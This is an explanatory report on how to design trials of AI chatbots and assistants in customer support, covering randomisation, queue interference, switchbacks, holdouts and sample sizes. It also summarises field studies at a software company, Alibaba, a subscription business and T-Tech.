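| Satisfied customers | Easy problems | Hard problems | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the bot | 90% of 70 | 60% of 30 | 81% of 100 |
| Bot | 85% of 60 | none | 85% of 60 |
| Staff, after the bot | 90% of 10 | 60% of 30 | 67.5% of 40 |
| Bot and staff together | 86% of 70 | 60% of 30 | 78% of 100 |

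The bot scores 17.5 points higher than the staff, but it does worse than they do on easy problems, and overall satisfaction has fallen by three points. It saves 240 minutes of staff time per 100 problems. The company may think this saving is worth the three-point drop, but it can only decide by looking at all 100 customers together.

Real differences in difficulty can be much larger. Pi, Yang and Liu (2024), in *Contact Complexity in Customer Service*, scored 450,000 Amazon chats for complexity and read 200 from each end of the scale. Staff resolved 85% of the simplest chats within the session and transferred 11%, but resolved 26% of the most complex ones and transferred 62%. A bot that took only the simplest chats could have a higher resolution rate than the staff average even if its answers were worse.

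A company can correct for part of this by comparing results within each type of problem, then weighting each type by its share of contacts before the bot was introduced. In the example, this returns staff satisfaction to 81%. But the correction misses differences within a type, since a bot may take the simplest refunds and leave the harder ones to staff. The company also has to sort problems using facts it knew before the contact began. Pi and colleagues' score depends partly on how many sentences the worker wrote, so a tool that shortened replies would make the same problem look simpler.

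Before-and-after comparisons also include the effects of everything else that changed. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied support workers at a large software company, some of whom got an AI assistant. Those who never received it resolved about 1.8 problems an hour when they started and about 2.5 after eight to ten months. A company that gave new hires a tool with no effect and compared their first month with their ninth could report a 39% improvement.

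### Randomising customers

The most direct solution is to assign customers to the bot at random. With enough customers, the two groups then have nearly the same mix of problems, moods and histories, and are also similar in ways that nobody recorded. Random assignment suits software that talks to customers itself, such as the referral bots that T-Tech compared.

Each customer should stay in one group for the whole trial, in every channel. If the software randomly reassigned customers at each contact, someone whose problem the bot failed to solve on Monday might be in the staff group on Friday, and the company would count her second contact against the staff. As with ratings, customers whom the bot transfers to staff still count in the bot's group.

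Randomising customers works less well when both groups wait for the same workers. The call centre described earlier receives 120 six-minute calls an hour and has 14 workers, so the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 87 seconds. Suppose an AI agent can settle a third of the calls it receives.

| Callers sent to the AI agent first | Calls reaching staff each hour | Average wait for a worker |
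|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 87 seconds |
| Half, during the trial | 100 | 16 seconds |
| All | 80 | 2 seconds |

During the trial, callers in both groups wait 16 seconds because they share a queue. The company finds no difference and may conclude that the AI agent has no effect on waiting, although using it for everyone would cut the wait from 87 seconds to two. The shared queue can also hide harm, because both groups wait longer if the agent hands over angry customers who need long calls.

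Li, Johari and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion*, describe this effect as interference between waiting customers and show that analyses that ignore it can be biased. Jia, Johari and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentation for Different Scheduling Policies on Queues*, describe the same problem in data centres that test new ways of assigning tasks to servers.

Small teams cope badly with bursts of calls. If the company gave each group its own queue and seven workers, the group without the AI agent would wait 221 seconds on average, far longer than customers normally do.

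Staffing affects the measured benefit in another way. Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions*, modelled trials in which participants sometimes need help from a limited number of staff, such as a phone programme that supports tuberculosis patients in Kenya. If the number of staff is fixed, recruiting more participants makes an effect easier to detect up to a point, then harder, because participants wait longer for help and benefit less. An AI agent that transfers customers to an overloaded team could look useless because those customers wait too long. Boutilier and colleagues recommend publishing a trial's service levels alongside its results.

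### Randomising workers

A worker who learns from an AI assistant will also use what she has learned in chats where it is turned off. Companies therefore usually randomise workers rather than chats, and let customers reach them as before. Alibaba did this in both of its trials, using employee IDs to assign workers.

In the trial of its AI agent, Alibaba labelled chats in both groups as suitable or unsuitable for the AI, even though workers in the control group had no AI. Wang and colleagues could therefore compare the suitable chats, which made up 5.8% of the total, between the two groups. Any company can do the same by running its sorting software on the control group's chats without acting on the result.

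The tool can also affect work it isn't used for. Wang and colleagues found that workers who supervised the AI agent got better ratings on their other chats because they could give those chats more attention. A company that used those other chats as its control group would overstate any harm from the AI. Comparing the workers with a separate group of workers avoids this.

Randomising workers doesn't make every later comparison fair. Wang and colleagues wanted to know how well workers recovered chats after different kinds of AI failure, but the control group had no AI failures for comparison. So they matched each of the 11,069 chats that the AI agent handled to a similar control chat, using 12 characteristics of the chat, customer and worker. Matching can't account for anything the company didn't record, so a customer who became frustrated with the AI may have been angrier than her match from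 the beginning.

Workers can also affect each other through a shared queue. *Causal Message Passing for Experiments with Unknown and General Network Interference* (2023) simulates a system that sends each job to one of the shortest queues. Doubling the speed of randomly chosen servers reduces the work the others receive. In a contact centre, workers who finish sooner with an AI assistant take more chats from the queue, which reduces the load on their colleagues in the control group.

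Routing can also undo the randomisation. Ni and colleagues report that Alibaba's routing system takes workers' past performance into account and that its rules stayed the same during the trial. If a tool raised workers' ratings and the system then sent them different customers, the groups would no longer have the same mix of cases. A company should keep both the routing rules and the performance scores they use unchanged until the trial ends.

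Workers who share an office may pass on the AI's suggestions to colleagues who don't have it. Randomising whole teams prevents some of this but leaves fewer units to compare. With six teams, three in each group, there are only 20 ways to draw the groups, so even the most extreme result in either direction would have a 2 in 20 chance of arising by luck. With eight teams there are 70 ways, and the chance falls to about 3%. Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, give eight as the minimum, recommend many more, and advise a statistical correction below about 40. They prefer randomising the smallest practical unit, because sharing between groups at least biases the result in a predictable direction, making the tool look weaker than it is.

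### Comparing early and late starters

Many managers won't choose workers by lot, but few can train everyone at once. When a company introduces a tool in stages, the workers who are still waiting can serve as a comparison group. The method is called *difference-in-differences*:

effect = change among workers who got the tool − change over the same months among workers who hadn't

Suppose the first group goes from solving 2.0 problems an hour to 2.5, while the others go from 1.7 to 1.9. The estimated effect is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Comparing only the later rates would give 0.6, which includes the 0.3 lead the first group already had.

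Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a software company that introduced an AI assistant gradually because it had a limited budget and only two people to run the training. Managers decided when each worker would be trained. Before getting the assistant, the workers who received it resolved 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never did. When the researchers adjusted only for date and location, the assistant appeared to raise resolutions per hour by 23.9%. When they also adjusted for each worker's usual performance and months of experience, the estimate fell to 15.2%.

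The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. That assumption fails if managers pick the workers who are improving fastest to get the tool. A company can plot both groups for several months before the launch to see whether they were changing at the same rate, though they could still have diverged later. Late in the rollout, simple versions of the method compare new users with people who already have the tool. If the tool is still helping the earlier users improve, this comparison underestimates its effect on the new users. Newer versions avoid this problem, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar or larger estimates with them.

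Drawing the starting dates at random would keep managers' choices from affecting the comparison, and everyone would still get the tool. This design gives no evidence about long-term effects, because the comparison ends when the last group starts.

### Switching the system on and off

In a *switchback* experiment, the company turns the system on for everyone during some periods and off during others, in random order. For example, an AI agent might answer all calls on some mornings and none on others. This way, nearly all callers who share a queue get the same service. Ride-hailing and delivery companies often use this design for a similar reason.

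A weakness of switchback experiments is that one period can affect the next. If a long queue builds up on a morning without the AI agent, the first callers of the afternoon still have to wait, and the agent looks worse than it is. Halving the error of the estimate takes a trial four times as long when there is no such carryover, but Hu and Wager (2022) show in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* that with carryover the standard design needs one at least eight times as long. Discarding the data from a *burn-in* period just after each switch brings this back close to four times.

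An hour's burn-in can be long enough for a queue to clear, but customers' unsolved problems can last longer. A customer who gets a wrong answer on Monday, with the agent on, may call again on Friday, when it is off. The company can attribute her second call to Monday, but she reaches a person instead of the agent, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if the agent were always on. Switching the agent on and off is therefore better for measuring waiting times and abandoned calls than repeat contacts. Switching is also a poor way to test an AI assistant for workers. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, workers who had used the assistant performed better during software outages than they had before they got it, so periods without it don't show how they would perform if they had never had it.

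The number of switches also limits precision, as *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) and *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) both point out. A company that switches once a day for four weeks has 28 assignments, even if it answers 100,000 calls. Switching more often gives more assignments but loses more data to burn-in. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) advises against switchbacks where carryover is strong, switching is expensive or the system changes quickly, as a bot does if its developers update it every week. Hu and Wager add that a December trial measures the effect under December's holidays and weather, which may differ from the effect in July.

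Li and colleagues propose randomising individual customers and using a mathematical model of the queue to correct for interference. They model a single server and test small price changes, so a call centre would have to adapt the model before relying on it.

### Keeping a permanent holdout

A company can keep a small random group of customers, perhaps 5%, on the old service after launching the new one. This *holdout* can show whether the effect lasts, whether updates help, and whether customers stay with the company longer. Alibaba ran one trial for four weeks and another for 17 days. It gave the tools to all workers the day after each trial ended, so neither could become a long-term comparison.

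Holdout customers still share a queue with everyone else. If the bot takes calls away from staff, holdout customers wait less than they would have without it. If the company then cuts staff, they may wait more. The old service can also deteriorate, because nobody updates its scripts any more and staff get less practice with easy questions, so after two years the bot may be outperforming a neglected service. If the new service is clearly better, the holdout also raises an ethical problem, because it denies that service to some customers at random. The company should decide in advance when to end the holdout.

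### Being offered a tool and using it

Alibaba gave workers access to the AI assistant by lottery, but they could choose whether to use it, and about 18% of those with access never did. Ni and colleagues also found that workers whose earlier ratings were in the bottom fifth used it in 39.3% of chats, compared with 18.3% for the top fifth. Comparing chats with and without the assistant could therefore make it look harmful even if it helped.

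The fair comparison is between all workers offered the tool and all workers not offered it. Access raised the average rating by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. To estimate the effect of *using* the assistant, the researchers used the lottery as an *instrumental variable*, something that changes how much people use the tool but has no other influence on the result. If the lottery changed ratings only by changing use, then

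effect of use = effect of the offer ÷ increase in use caused by the offer = 0.042 ÷ 0.228 = 0.184 points

The offer raised use of the assistant by 22.8 percentage points, so its effect on the average outcome is less than a quarter of the effect of using the assistant in every chat instead of none.

The calculation is valid only if the lottery is random, the offer increases use, nobody uses the tool less because of the offer, and the offer has no effect except through use. Ni and colleagues checked the last condition by looking at workers who had access but never used the assistant, and found no significant change in their results. The 0.184 applies to workers who used the tool because it was offered, and may not hold for reluctant workers who are required to use it. A company that plans to offer the tool on the same terms should expect an effect closer to 0.042.

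Offering customers a bot often affects even those who don't use it. They still have to find the button for a person, and they may then join a shorter queue because the bot has helped others. Dividing the effect of the offer by the share of customers who use the bot would attribute all of this to conversations with the bot, so the effect of the offer is the safer figure to report.

### How many contacts a trial needs

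Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give a common rule for the number of observations in each group:

n = 16 × σ² ÷ δ²

Here δ is the smallest change worth detecting and σ² is the variance of the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate p, the variance is p × (1 − p). A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a change of δ, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no change. For a one-point change in a repeat rate of 38%, each group needs

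16 × 0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 0.01² = 37,696 chats, or about 38,000.

Detecting a two-point change takes a quarter as many chats as detecting a one-point change. An uneven split takes more chats in total than an even one. With a 5% holdout, detecting a one-point change takes about 20,000 chats in the holdout and 377,000 outside it.

The rule assumes that every chat is independent. If a company randomises workers, chats handled by the same person tend to have similar results, so each extra chat adds less information. The company has to multiply the sample by the *design effect*,

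1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of chats per worker and ρ, the *intra-cluster correlation*, measures how alike one worker's chats are. Workers in Ni and colleagues' data handled about 430 chats each. If ρ is 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 429 × 0.01 = 5.29, and each group needs about 200,000 chats from 464 workers.

The value of 0.01 for ρ is an assumption, and the required sample size is very sensitive to it. Stuart, Becque and colleagues (2020) reviewed 17 primary care trials in *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level*. For patients who came back with new or worsening symptoms, the closest equivalent to a repeat contact, the typical correlation within a practice was 0.01, but a quarter of the values were about 0.07 or higher. At 0.07, the company would need nearly 1.2 million chats per group. It should estimate ρ from its own records before setting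 the trial's size.

Adding workers to the trial helps more than running it for longer. If the outcomes of one worker's chats have a correlation of 0.01, 430 chats from that worker give as much information as 81 independent ones, and 860 chats give as much as 90. Measuring each worker before the trial also helps, because the company can then subtract lasting differences between workers. Ni and colleagues had nearly 6,000 workers and four weeks of earlier data. Their standard error for the repeat rate was 0.2 points, so the trial could reliably detect a change of about 0.6 points.

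Randomising customers causes a milder version of the problem, because one customer may have several contacts. Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment for which the simple rule gave a duration of one week and the corrected method gave four weeks.

Trials that measure customer ratings need to be large because few customers give them. In Ni and colleagues' data, customers rated 15% of chats, and the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.80. Detecting a change of 0.1 points takes 16 × 1.80² ÷ 0.1² = 5,184 rated chats per group. Collecting that many ratings takes about 35,000 chats per group, before any allowance for clustering.

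### A checklist before launch

A company should settle the following points in writing before the first customer meets the system.

1. Baseline: collect several weeks of data for both groups, using the definitions that will apply during the trial, and save the list of who is in which group. The software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied had run a small randomised pilot, but the researchers couldn't identify the control workers afterwards and had to compare the treated ones with other colleagues.
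2. Primary outcome: choose one measure that will decide whether the system has worked, such as the share of customers whose problem is over after seven days. Count everyone assigned to each group, whichever channel they ended up in.
3. Guardrail measures: list what must not get worse, and by how much. For an AI agent these might be abandoned calls, complaints, waiting time and ratings. Record staffing levels too, since they affect all of these.
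4. Observation period: run the trial for whole weeks and for as long as the sample size requires, then wait until the last customer's follow-up period has ended. Don't stop early because the result looks good, since random swings will sometimes produce a good week.
5. Subgroups: name the few that matter, such as new customers or billing problems, and define them by facts known before the contact. "Chats that the bot escalated" is not a valid subgroup, because the control group has no equivalent. Each subgroup needs a large enough sample of its own. If a company tests ten independent subgroups at the usual 5% level and the system has no effect in any of them, it still has a 40% chance of finding at least one apparent effect.

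## What field studies found when AI assists support workers

Few published studies of AI assistants would pass the checklist above. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) lists only one field experiment in customer support, the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Apart from a pilot with about 50 workers, that study was not randomised, because managers chose who got the tool first. Alibaba has run a fully randomised trial, and a subscription business gave its staff a similar tool on staggered dates. In all three studies, the software suggested replies and the worker decided what to send.

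### Long technical chats at a software company

Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 5,172 workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered small US businesses' questions about topics such as payroll, taxes and logins. Chats averaged 40 minutes. Of these workers, 1,636 got the assistant, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Its maker built it on an early GPT model and trained it on the company's past chats, marking those by the best workers. It suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and workers followed 38% of its suggestions.

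| Outcome | Usual level | Change with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Problems resolved per hour | 2.0 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Handle time | 43 minutes | −3.7 minutes (9%) |
| Chats finished per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 (15%) |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 points (could be chance) |
| Net promoter score | 80 | −0.1 (could be chance) |
| Customer asks for a manager | 3.8% of chats | −0.9 points |
| Tone of the customer's messages, from −1 to 1 | 0.14 | +0.18 |

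The main result, a 15% rise in problems resolved per hour, came almost entirely from workers finishing more chats per hour rather than resolving a larger share of them. Shorter chats account for about nine points of the rise, since cutting handle time by 8.5% lets a worker fit in 9% more chats. The rest came from workers handling more chats at once. Goes and colleagues found that this led workers to resolve fewer problems, but here the share resolved held up. The 95% confidence interval for the change in that share runs from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 3.0, so a serious loss of quality is unlikely.

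Resolutions per hour can hide poor service. A worker who finishes 2.5 chats an hour and resolves 80% of them resolves two problems an hour, and so does a worker who finishes four and resolves half. Over two hours, the first leaves one customer without a solution and the second leaves four. The measure is close to the (1 − r) ÷ T term in the labour formula, so it is a good guide to staff costs, but a company also has to report the share of chats resolved.

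The software company used an algorithm to score how well each worker resolved problems each month, based on the text of the chats and customers' later contacts. The later contacts make the score better evidence than a customer's silence. But if AI-written replies raise the score just by being fluent, it could hide a small fall in quality. Some subcontractors didn't record quality consistently, so the resolution figures cover little more than half of the data behind the speed figures.

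Customers wrote in a friendlier tone to workers who had the assistant, but were no more willing to recommend them. The tool's training favoured replies that express empathy, which may have improved the mood of the chat without changing what the customer got from it. Requests for a manager fell by about a quarter, or by about 15% if the usual rate was nearer 6%, as the paper's text states. The researchers counted requests partly because they had no data on how often a manager took over.

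Workers with less than six months' experience were about ten percentage points less likely to leave when they had the AI tool, against a usual rate of 25%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues trust this result less than their others. A person leaves only once, so the researchers couldn't compare the same worker with and without the tool. Managers may also have given the tool to people they expected to stay.

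New and lower-scoring workers gained the most. Workers whose scores were in the bottom fifth before the tool arrived resolved 36% more problems an hour, while those in the top fifth resolved no more than before. Workers in their first month resolved 0.7 more problems an hour, and those with more than a year in the job did not improve. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who did not.

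The time saved also depended on how common the problem was. The assistant shortened chats by about 10% on the most common topics, 14% on moderately rare ones, and 11% on the rarest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that workers already know how to handle common problems, such as password resets, and that the software had too few examples of the rarest ones to help much. If a bot takes the common questions, an assistant may help the remaining staff slightly more.

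### Short chats at Alibaba

Ni and colleagues studied workers who chatted with Taobao customers after a chatbot had failed to settle a refund, exchange or delivery problem. The workers typically had two or three chats open at once, and the chats lasted just under eight minutes. From 23 January to 19 February 2024, Alibaba gave 2,895 of 5,940 workers an assistant that showed two lines of text, a diagnosis of the problem and a proposed solution. All 5,940 had been in the job for less than a year.

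At Alibaba, access to the assistant cut the time to identify the customer's problem by 7.9% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%, or about three seconds and five seconds on an average chat. The overall effect had to be small because identifying the problem takes only 36 of the chat's 466 seconds. Workers with the assistant handled no more chats a day than those without it. The number of problems resolved per hour would probably have risen very little.

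The average customer rating rose by 0.042 points, and the share of rated chats that received one or two stars fell by 1.2 percentage points, from 35%. Workers who used the tool replied faster both at the start of the chat, when it made its suggestions, and at the end. They also sent more messages for each message the customer sent. Customers wrote shorter messages, uploaded fewer pictures and more often just said "yes" or "thanks".

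The share of chats followed by another contact about the same problem within three days, 38% at baseline, did not change. The trial was large enough to rule out an effect of more than about 0.4 percentage points in either direction. Ni and colleagues attribute this to the company's standard procedures, which determine what a worker may offer and which stayed the same. The assistant could help a worker find the right refund rule sooner, but a customer unhappy with the rule had the same reason to come back.

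### Suggested replies and the customer's mood

*Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* (Zhang and Narayandas, 2026) covers 138 workers and 256,934 chats at a company that sells subscriptions, from December 2020 to November 2021. The company gave workers the assistant on different dates, starting in January 2021. The workers' earlier speed, workload and experience didn't predict those dates, which supports treating the dates as random. By the end everyone had the assistant, so the study compares workers who had it with workers still waiting for it.

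The study mainly measured how quickly workers replied and how positive the customer's last message was, adjusted for the mood of the first. Workers with the assistant replied 22% faster, according to *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the research. They also sent more messages, and their messages scored higher for empathy, information and solutions. The newest staff again sped up the most. Among workers with more than about six months in the job, the improvement in customers' mood was too small to distinguish from chance.

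A friendly last message is weak evidence that the problem is over. The assistant helped workers find out why customers wanted to cancel a subscription and suggest alternatives, and those customers' mood improved noticeably. When customers complained again about the same problem, workers replied faster but mood barely improved. Those complaints came from lasting faults in the company's operations, such as recurring delivery problems, which a better-worded reply could not fix. Alibaba's unchanged repeat rate fits this explanation.

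Fast replies could also worsen customers' mood. When a worker answered very quickly after a chatbot had failed to understand a customer, the customer suspected that they were still talking to a bot. Longer delays improved these customers' mood. A company could slow its workers' replies, but customers would then wait longer. Zhang and Narayandas also suggest telling the customer that a person is answering and that the AI only offers suggestions, which seems better to try first. A company that judges an assistant by reply speed should look separately at customers who come from a failed chatbot.

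In *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, Zhang and Narayandas found that an AI assistant at a meal delivery company improved the mood of staff who worked only in chat, but worsened the mood of staff who used it for only part of their work because they also handled other channels. The researchers attribute the decline to the AI changing the standard against which those staff judged their work. A company that surveys only the staff who work solely in chat would miss this decline.

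### Why the ratings and repeat results differ

Ratings rose at Alibaba and stayed flat at the software company. One likely reason is that Alibaba had more room to improve. More than a third of its rated chats got one or two stars, while the software company already had a net promoter score of 80. The surveys also differed. Alibaba's customers rated the service just after a short chat, in which a quicker, more active worker is easy to notice. The software company asked a random sample of customers whether they would recommend the worker after a 40-minute session on a technical fault. Those customers may care less about saving a few minutes than about getting the software working again.

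The two studies' findings on resolution are more similar than their headline results suggest. At the software company, workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour because they handled more customers, but the share of chats resolved didn't clearly change. At Alibaba, the assistant made service slightly quicker and more pleasant, but repeat contacts didn't change. Neither study shows that customers were more likely to have their problems settled when workers had an assistant.

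One hint to the contrary comes from a second estimate by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, based on the dates when whole teams started. A manager's view of an individual worker is less likely to influence those dates. This method gives a gain of 0.55 problems an hour instead of 0.30, and the difference comes from a larger rise in the share of problems resolved. The main estimate of 0.30 is more cautious, so it is the better figure to quote.

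Brynjolfsson and colleagues' rough calculation is that the software company could probably have served the same customers with 12% fewer hours of work. Alibaba's results show no such saving. A manager deciding whether to buy an assistant should therefore consider which company's chats are more like their own. An assistant can save a lot of time if workers spend most of a long conversation working out what is wrong, but little if they diagnose the problem in half a minute and then wait for a seller to approve a refund.

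### Whether the best workers get worse

At the software company, the top fifth of workers saw small but statistically significant falls in the share of chats they resolved and in customer satisfaction. At Alibaba, the effects of access varied even more between workers:

| Workers, by earlier ratings | Share of chats using the assistant | Chat length | Rating, in points | Repeats within three days, in points |
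|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39% | −5.7% | +0.81 | 0.0 |
| Second | 25% | −1.6% | +0.19 | −0.1 |
| Middle | 22% | −2.3% | +0.08 | −0.2 |
| Fourth | 18% | +0.3% | −0.02 | −0.3 |
| Top fifth | 18% | +1.3% | −0.28 | +0.9 |

Only the top fifth of workers had a repeat rate that changed by more than chance would explain. They were the best in a group of fairly new workers.

Ni and colleagues attribute the decline to interrupted attention. They measured how long a worker spent away from each chat, from a message in that chat until the worker returned after messaging in others. The assistant helped top workers start chats quickly, and they then seem to have turned to other customers. Using it increased their time away by about 27%, and half of their switches were to chats in the opening stage. They replied more slowly in the later stages, when the customer was waiting for the solution to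 go through. Repeat contacts within ten minutes rose by 3.5 points, while those between ten minutes and three days hardly changed. This pattern would fit customers contacting support again because they thought the worker had left.

Ni and colleagues tested other explanations. The top workers didn't get different kinds of problems or less accurate suggestions, and they didn't take longer to decide whether to use a suggestion. They relied on the tool less than weaker workers did, and they had no more chats open than similar workers without it. The researchers still say only that the evidence is consistent with interruption. In particular, if the tool had no effect, an increase in time away as large as the one they found would arise by chance between 5% and 10% of the time.

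A bigger doubt is how both studies identified the best workers. Workers at the top of a ranking have probably been a little lucky, so their scores tend to fall afterwards with or without a new tool, an effect called *regression to the mean*. Ni and colleagues ranked workers on the four weeks before the trial and measured change from the same four weeks. A worker received about 30 ratings in that time, and luck can easily shift an average of that many ratings by 0.3 points.

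Comparing assisted workers with control workers in the same fifth would remove this effect, but the published figures suggest that the estimates don't fully remove it. In the lowest fifth, assisted workers' average rating rose by 0.80, from 2.18 to 2.98, and the estimated effect is 0.81. That implies that control workers in the same fifth didn't improve at all, although their luck should have improved too. In the top fifth, assisted workers' ratings fell by 0.16 and the estimated effect is −0.28, which implies that control workers improved when their luck should have worsened. The averages and the estimates may weight workers differently, so this is uncertain, but some of the gain at the bottom and some of the loss at the top is probably luck evening out.

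Ni and colleagues didn't rank workers by repeat contacts, so luck in the ranking is less likely to explain the rise of 0.9 points. However, with five groups there is a 23% chance that at least one will show a false effect of this kind. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found small falls in quality among workers with more than a year in the job, and grouping workers by experience doesn't select the lucky ones. A small decline among the best workers is therefore plausible, though its size is uncertain and it is much clearer that they gain little.

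A company can check its own staff by ranking them on one month's results and using a different month as the baseline. Asking staff whether the suggestions help is not enough. In an anonymous survey five months after the Alibaba trial, 61% of the 93 top-ranked workers who replied agreed that the suggestions improved the quality of their service.

### Old tools and current ones

All of these assistants predate current models. The software company's tool ran on a GPT model from 2020, and the subscription company's tool was in use in 2021 and didn't change during the study. Alibaba developed its assistant in 2023. Current models diagnose problems more accurately and can draw on more of a customer's history, so they would probably save more time. They might also help experienced workers, who had little to learn from suggestions based on what their colleagues usually wrote.

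A better model wouldn't necessarily reduce repeat contacts. At Alibaba, what workers were allowed to offer limited the outcome, and even a perfect explanation of the refund policy doesn't change the policy. A company that wants fewer repeat contacts may have to change its rules as well as its software, and test the two changes separately to see which one worked.

Companies have also given the software more to do. In August 2024, six months after its assistant trial, Alibaba tested a system that Wang and colleagues call an AI agent. It handled suitable chats itself while workers supervised.

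## What field studies found when AI answers customers itself

In a 17-day trial in August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 302 support workers to supervise an AI agent and 345 to answer every chat themselves. Wang and colleagues analysed 680,676 chats. Alibaba's software classed 5.8% of them as suitable for the AI because they concerned standard issues, most often payments.

As in Alibaba's earlier trial, these customers had already tried a rule-based chatbot. If a chat was suitable, the AI agent read the customer's order and chat history, asked questions to identify the problem, and followed the workers' standard procedures. One program checked the conversation for signs of frustration, and another checked for requests the agent couldn't handle. Either could pass the chat to the supervising worker, who could also take over at any time.

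| Change compared with control workers | Suitable chats | Other chats | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat length | −15.5% | −1.8% | −3.1% |
| Repeats within seven days | +2.3 points (could be chance) | +0.2 points (could be chance) | +0.3 points (could be chance) |
| Rating, out of five | −0.41 | +0.09 | +0.06 (could be chance) |

The paper's regression gives an estimated fall in length of 15.5% for suitable chats, not the 16.8% the paper reports. The regression uses the logarithm of chat length, so a coefficient of b means a change of e^b − 1, and the coefficient here is −0.168.

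These results are the most reliable in the study because they compare randomly assigned groups of workers. Suitable chats became shorter, and customers liked them less. The effect on repeat contacts is less clear, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.6 percentage points to a rise of 5.2. When the researchers averaged the results by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant. The AI agent may therefore have left a few more customers in every hundred with an unsolved problem, but the trial had too few suitable chats to be sure.

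### Which chats customers disliked

In Wang and colleagues' study, the AI agent finished 35% of its chats alone, and a worker took over the other 65%. The table compares 11,069 of these chats with similar ones that control workers handled from start to finish.

| How the chat ended | Share of AI chats | Length | Repeats within seven days | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished it alone | 35% | −48% | −0.6 points (could be chance) | −0.86 |
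| Software passed it on because the request was beyond the AI | 44% | +21% | +0.4 points (could be chance) | −0.01 (could be chance) |
| The worker chose to step in | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points (could be chance) | −0.52 |
| Software passed it on because the customer was frustrated | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |

Chats the AI finished alone were 48% shorter. The paper gives 64.6%, but that is a logarithmic coefficient, not a percentage change.

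Frustrated customers gave the lowest ratings relative to their matches, but there were few of them. When each change in rating is weighted by its share of chats, about two-thirds of the overall fall comes from chats that the AI finished alone. A containment dashboard would count all of these chats as successes.

For all the figures in this second table, the researchers matched chats on how they began instead of randomising them, but they grouped the AI's chats by how they ended.

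Suppose one customer in ten becomes frustrated whoever answers, and frustrated customers give a rating of 2 while everyone else gives a 4. The AI's frustrated chats then average 2. The chats matched to them include only the normal share of frustrated customers, so they average 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8. The AI would appear to lower ratings by 1.8 points even though it had no effect. This mismatch probably accounts for some of the 0.93-point fall and the six-point rise in repeats.

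The same bias should make the AI look better in the chats it finished alone, because nobody in them became visibly frustrated or asked for something it couldn't do. Customers still rated these chats 0.86 points lower, so the dislike is probably real. The unchanged repeat rate is less reassuring, because chats this smooth should have led to fewer repeats than an ordinary mix of chats.

### Why the timing of the handover seems to matter

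Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results with frustrated customers to workers taking over too late. The software passed on difficult requests early in the chat, and workers who chose to step in also did so early. But when frustration triggered the handover, it usually came only near the end, after several failed exchanges.

Workers also put less effort into chats they took over from the AI after the customer had become frustrated. They sent an average of 8.9 messages in these chats, compared with about ten in other escalated chats. Based on a language model's scoring of the transcripts, they also asked fewer useful questions, offered weaker solutions and took less initiative, but showed as much empathy. The researchers suggest that workers try less hard when they think they can't save a conversation.

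Pay may have contributed. Alibaba multiplied a worker's pay for ordinary chats by a quality score, but the paper describes pay for suitable chats as depending only on their number. If the multiplier didn't apply to suitable chats, a worker with several chats open had a financial reason to neglect an angry customer the AI had passed on and help someone else.

The evidence for early intervention is suggestive but not conclusive. Workers chose which chats to enter, and they may have picked the ones they knew how to fix. A late handover may also be a sign of a difficult problem rather than a cause of failure. A company could test whether early intervention helps by randomly varying how much frustration triggers a handover, then comparing repeat contacts and ratings across all the chats in each group, including those never handed over.

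### Better service in the other chats

The 0.09-point rise for chats that the AI didn't touch does rest on random assignment. Workers who supervised the AI switched away from these customers slightly less often and spent about six seconds less per chat attending to other customers. They still had about three chats open at a time, but the AI now did some of the typing.

This small gain outweighed the AI's larger loss because it applied to 16 times as many chats. If s is the share of chats that go to the AI, the average rating changes by

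0.091 × (1 − s) − 0.412 × s

At Alibaba's 5.8%, the gain is about 0.06 points. The gain falls to zero when s is 18%, or 12% if the calculation uses the smaller gain the researchers found with hourly data. A company that gave half its chats to this agent would therefore see ratings fall, unless workers' other customers benefited more as the AI took on more work. They might, since each worker would have fewer conversations to handle, but the harder chats would also make up more of the remaining work, which is tiring.

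### Trials with newer models

Few published trials randomly assign customers to either a current AI agent or support workers and then check whether their problems were solved, and public services seem to have published none. Wang and colleagues describe the evidence on customer-facing agents as scarce. Most companies that test a new agent compare it with their previous bot, as Gupta and colleagues did at Nubank.

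T-Tech has published a comparison of AI customer support with staff. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes software that learned from records of what workers clicked and wrote. The software proposes the next step, such as opening a form or sending a message, and a second model estimates how likely a worker would be to approve it. If the estimate is high enough, the software carries out the step. Otherwise a worker takes over.

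In a seven-day trial with about 15,500 customers in each group, staff spent 139 seconds per customer when the service used the software and 227 seconds when people ran it entirely, a 39% reduction. The software finished 45% of sessions without a worker. T-Tech's quality assessors scored random samples of chats without knowing which group they came from and found no significant difference in how correctly the chats were handled.

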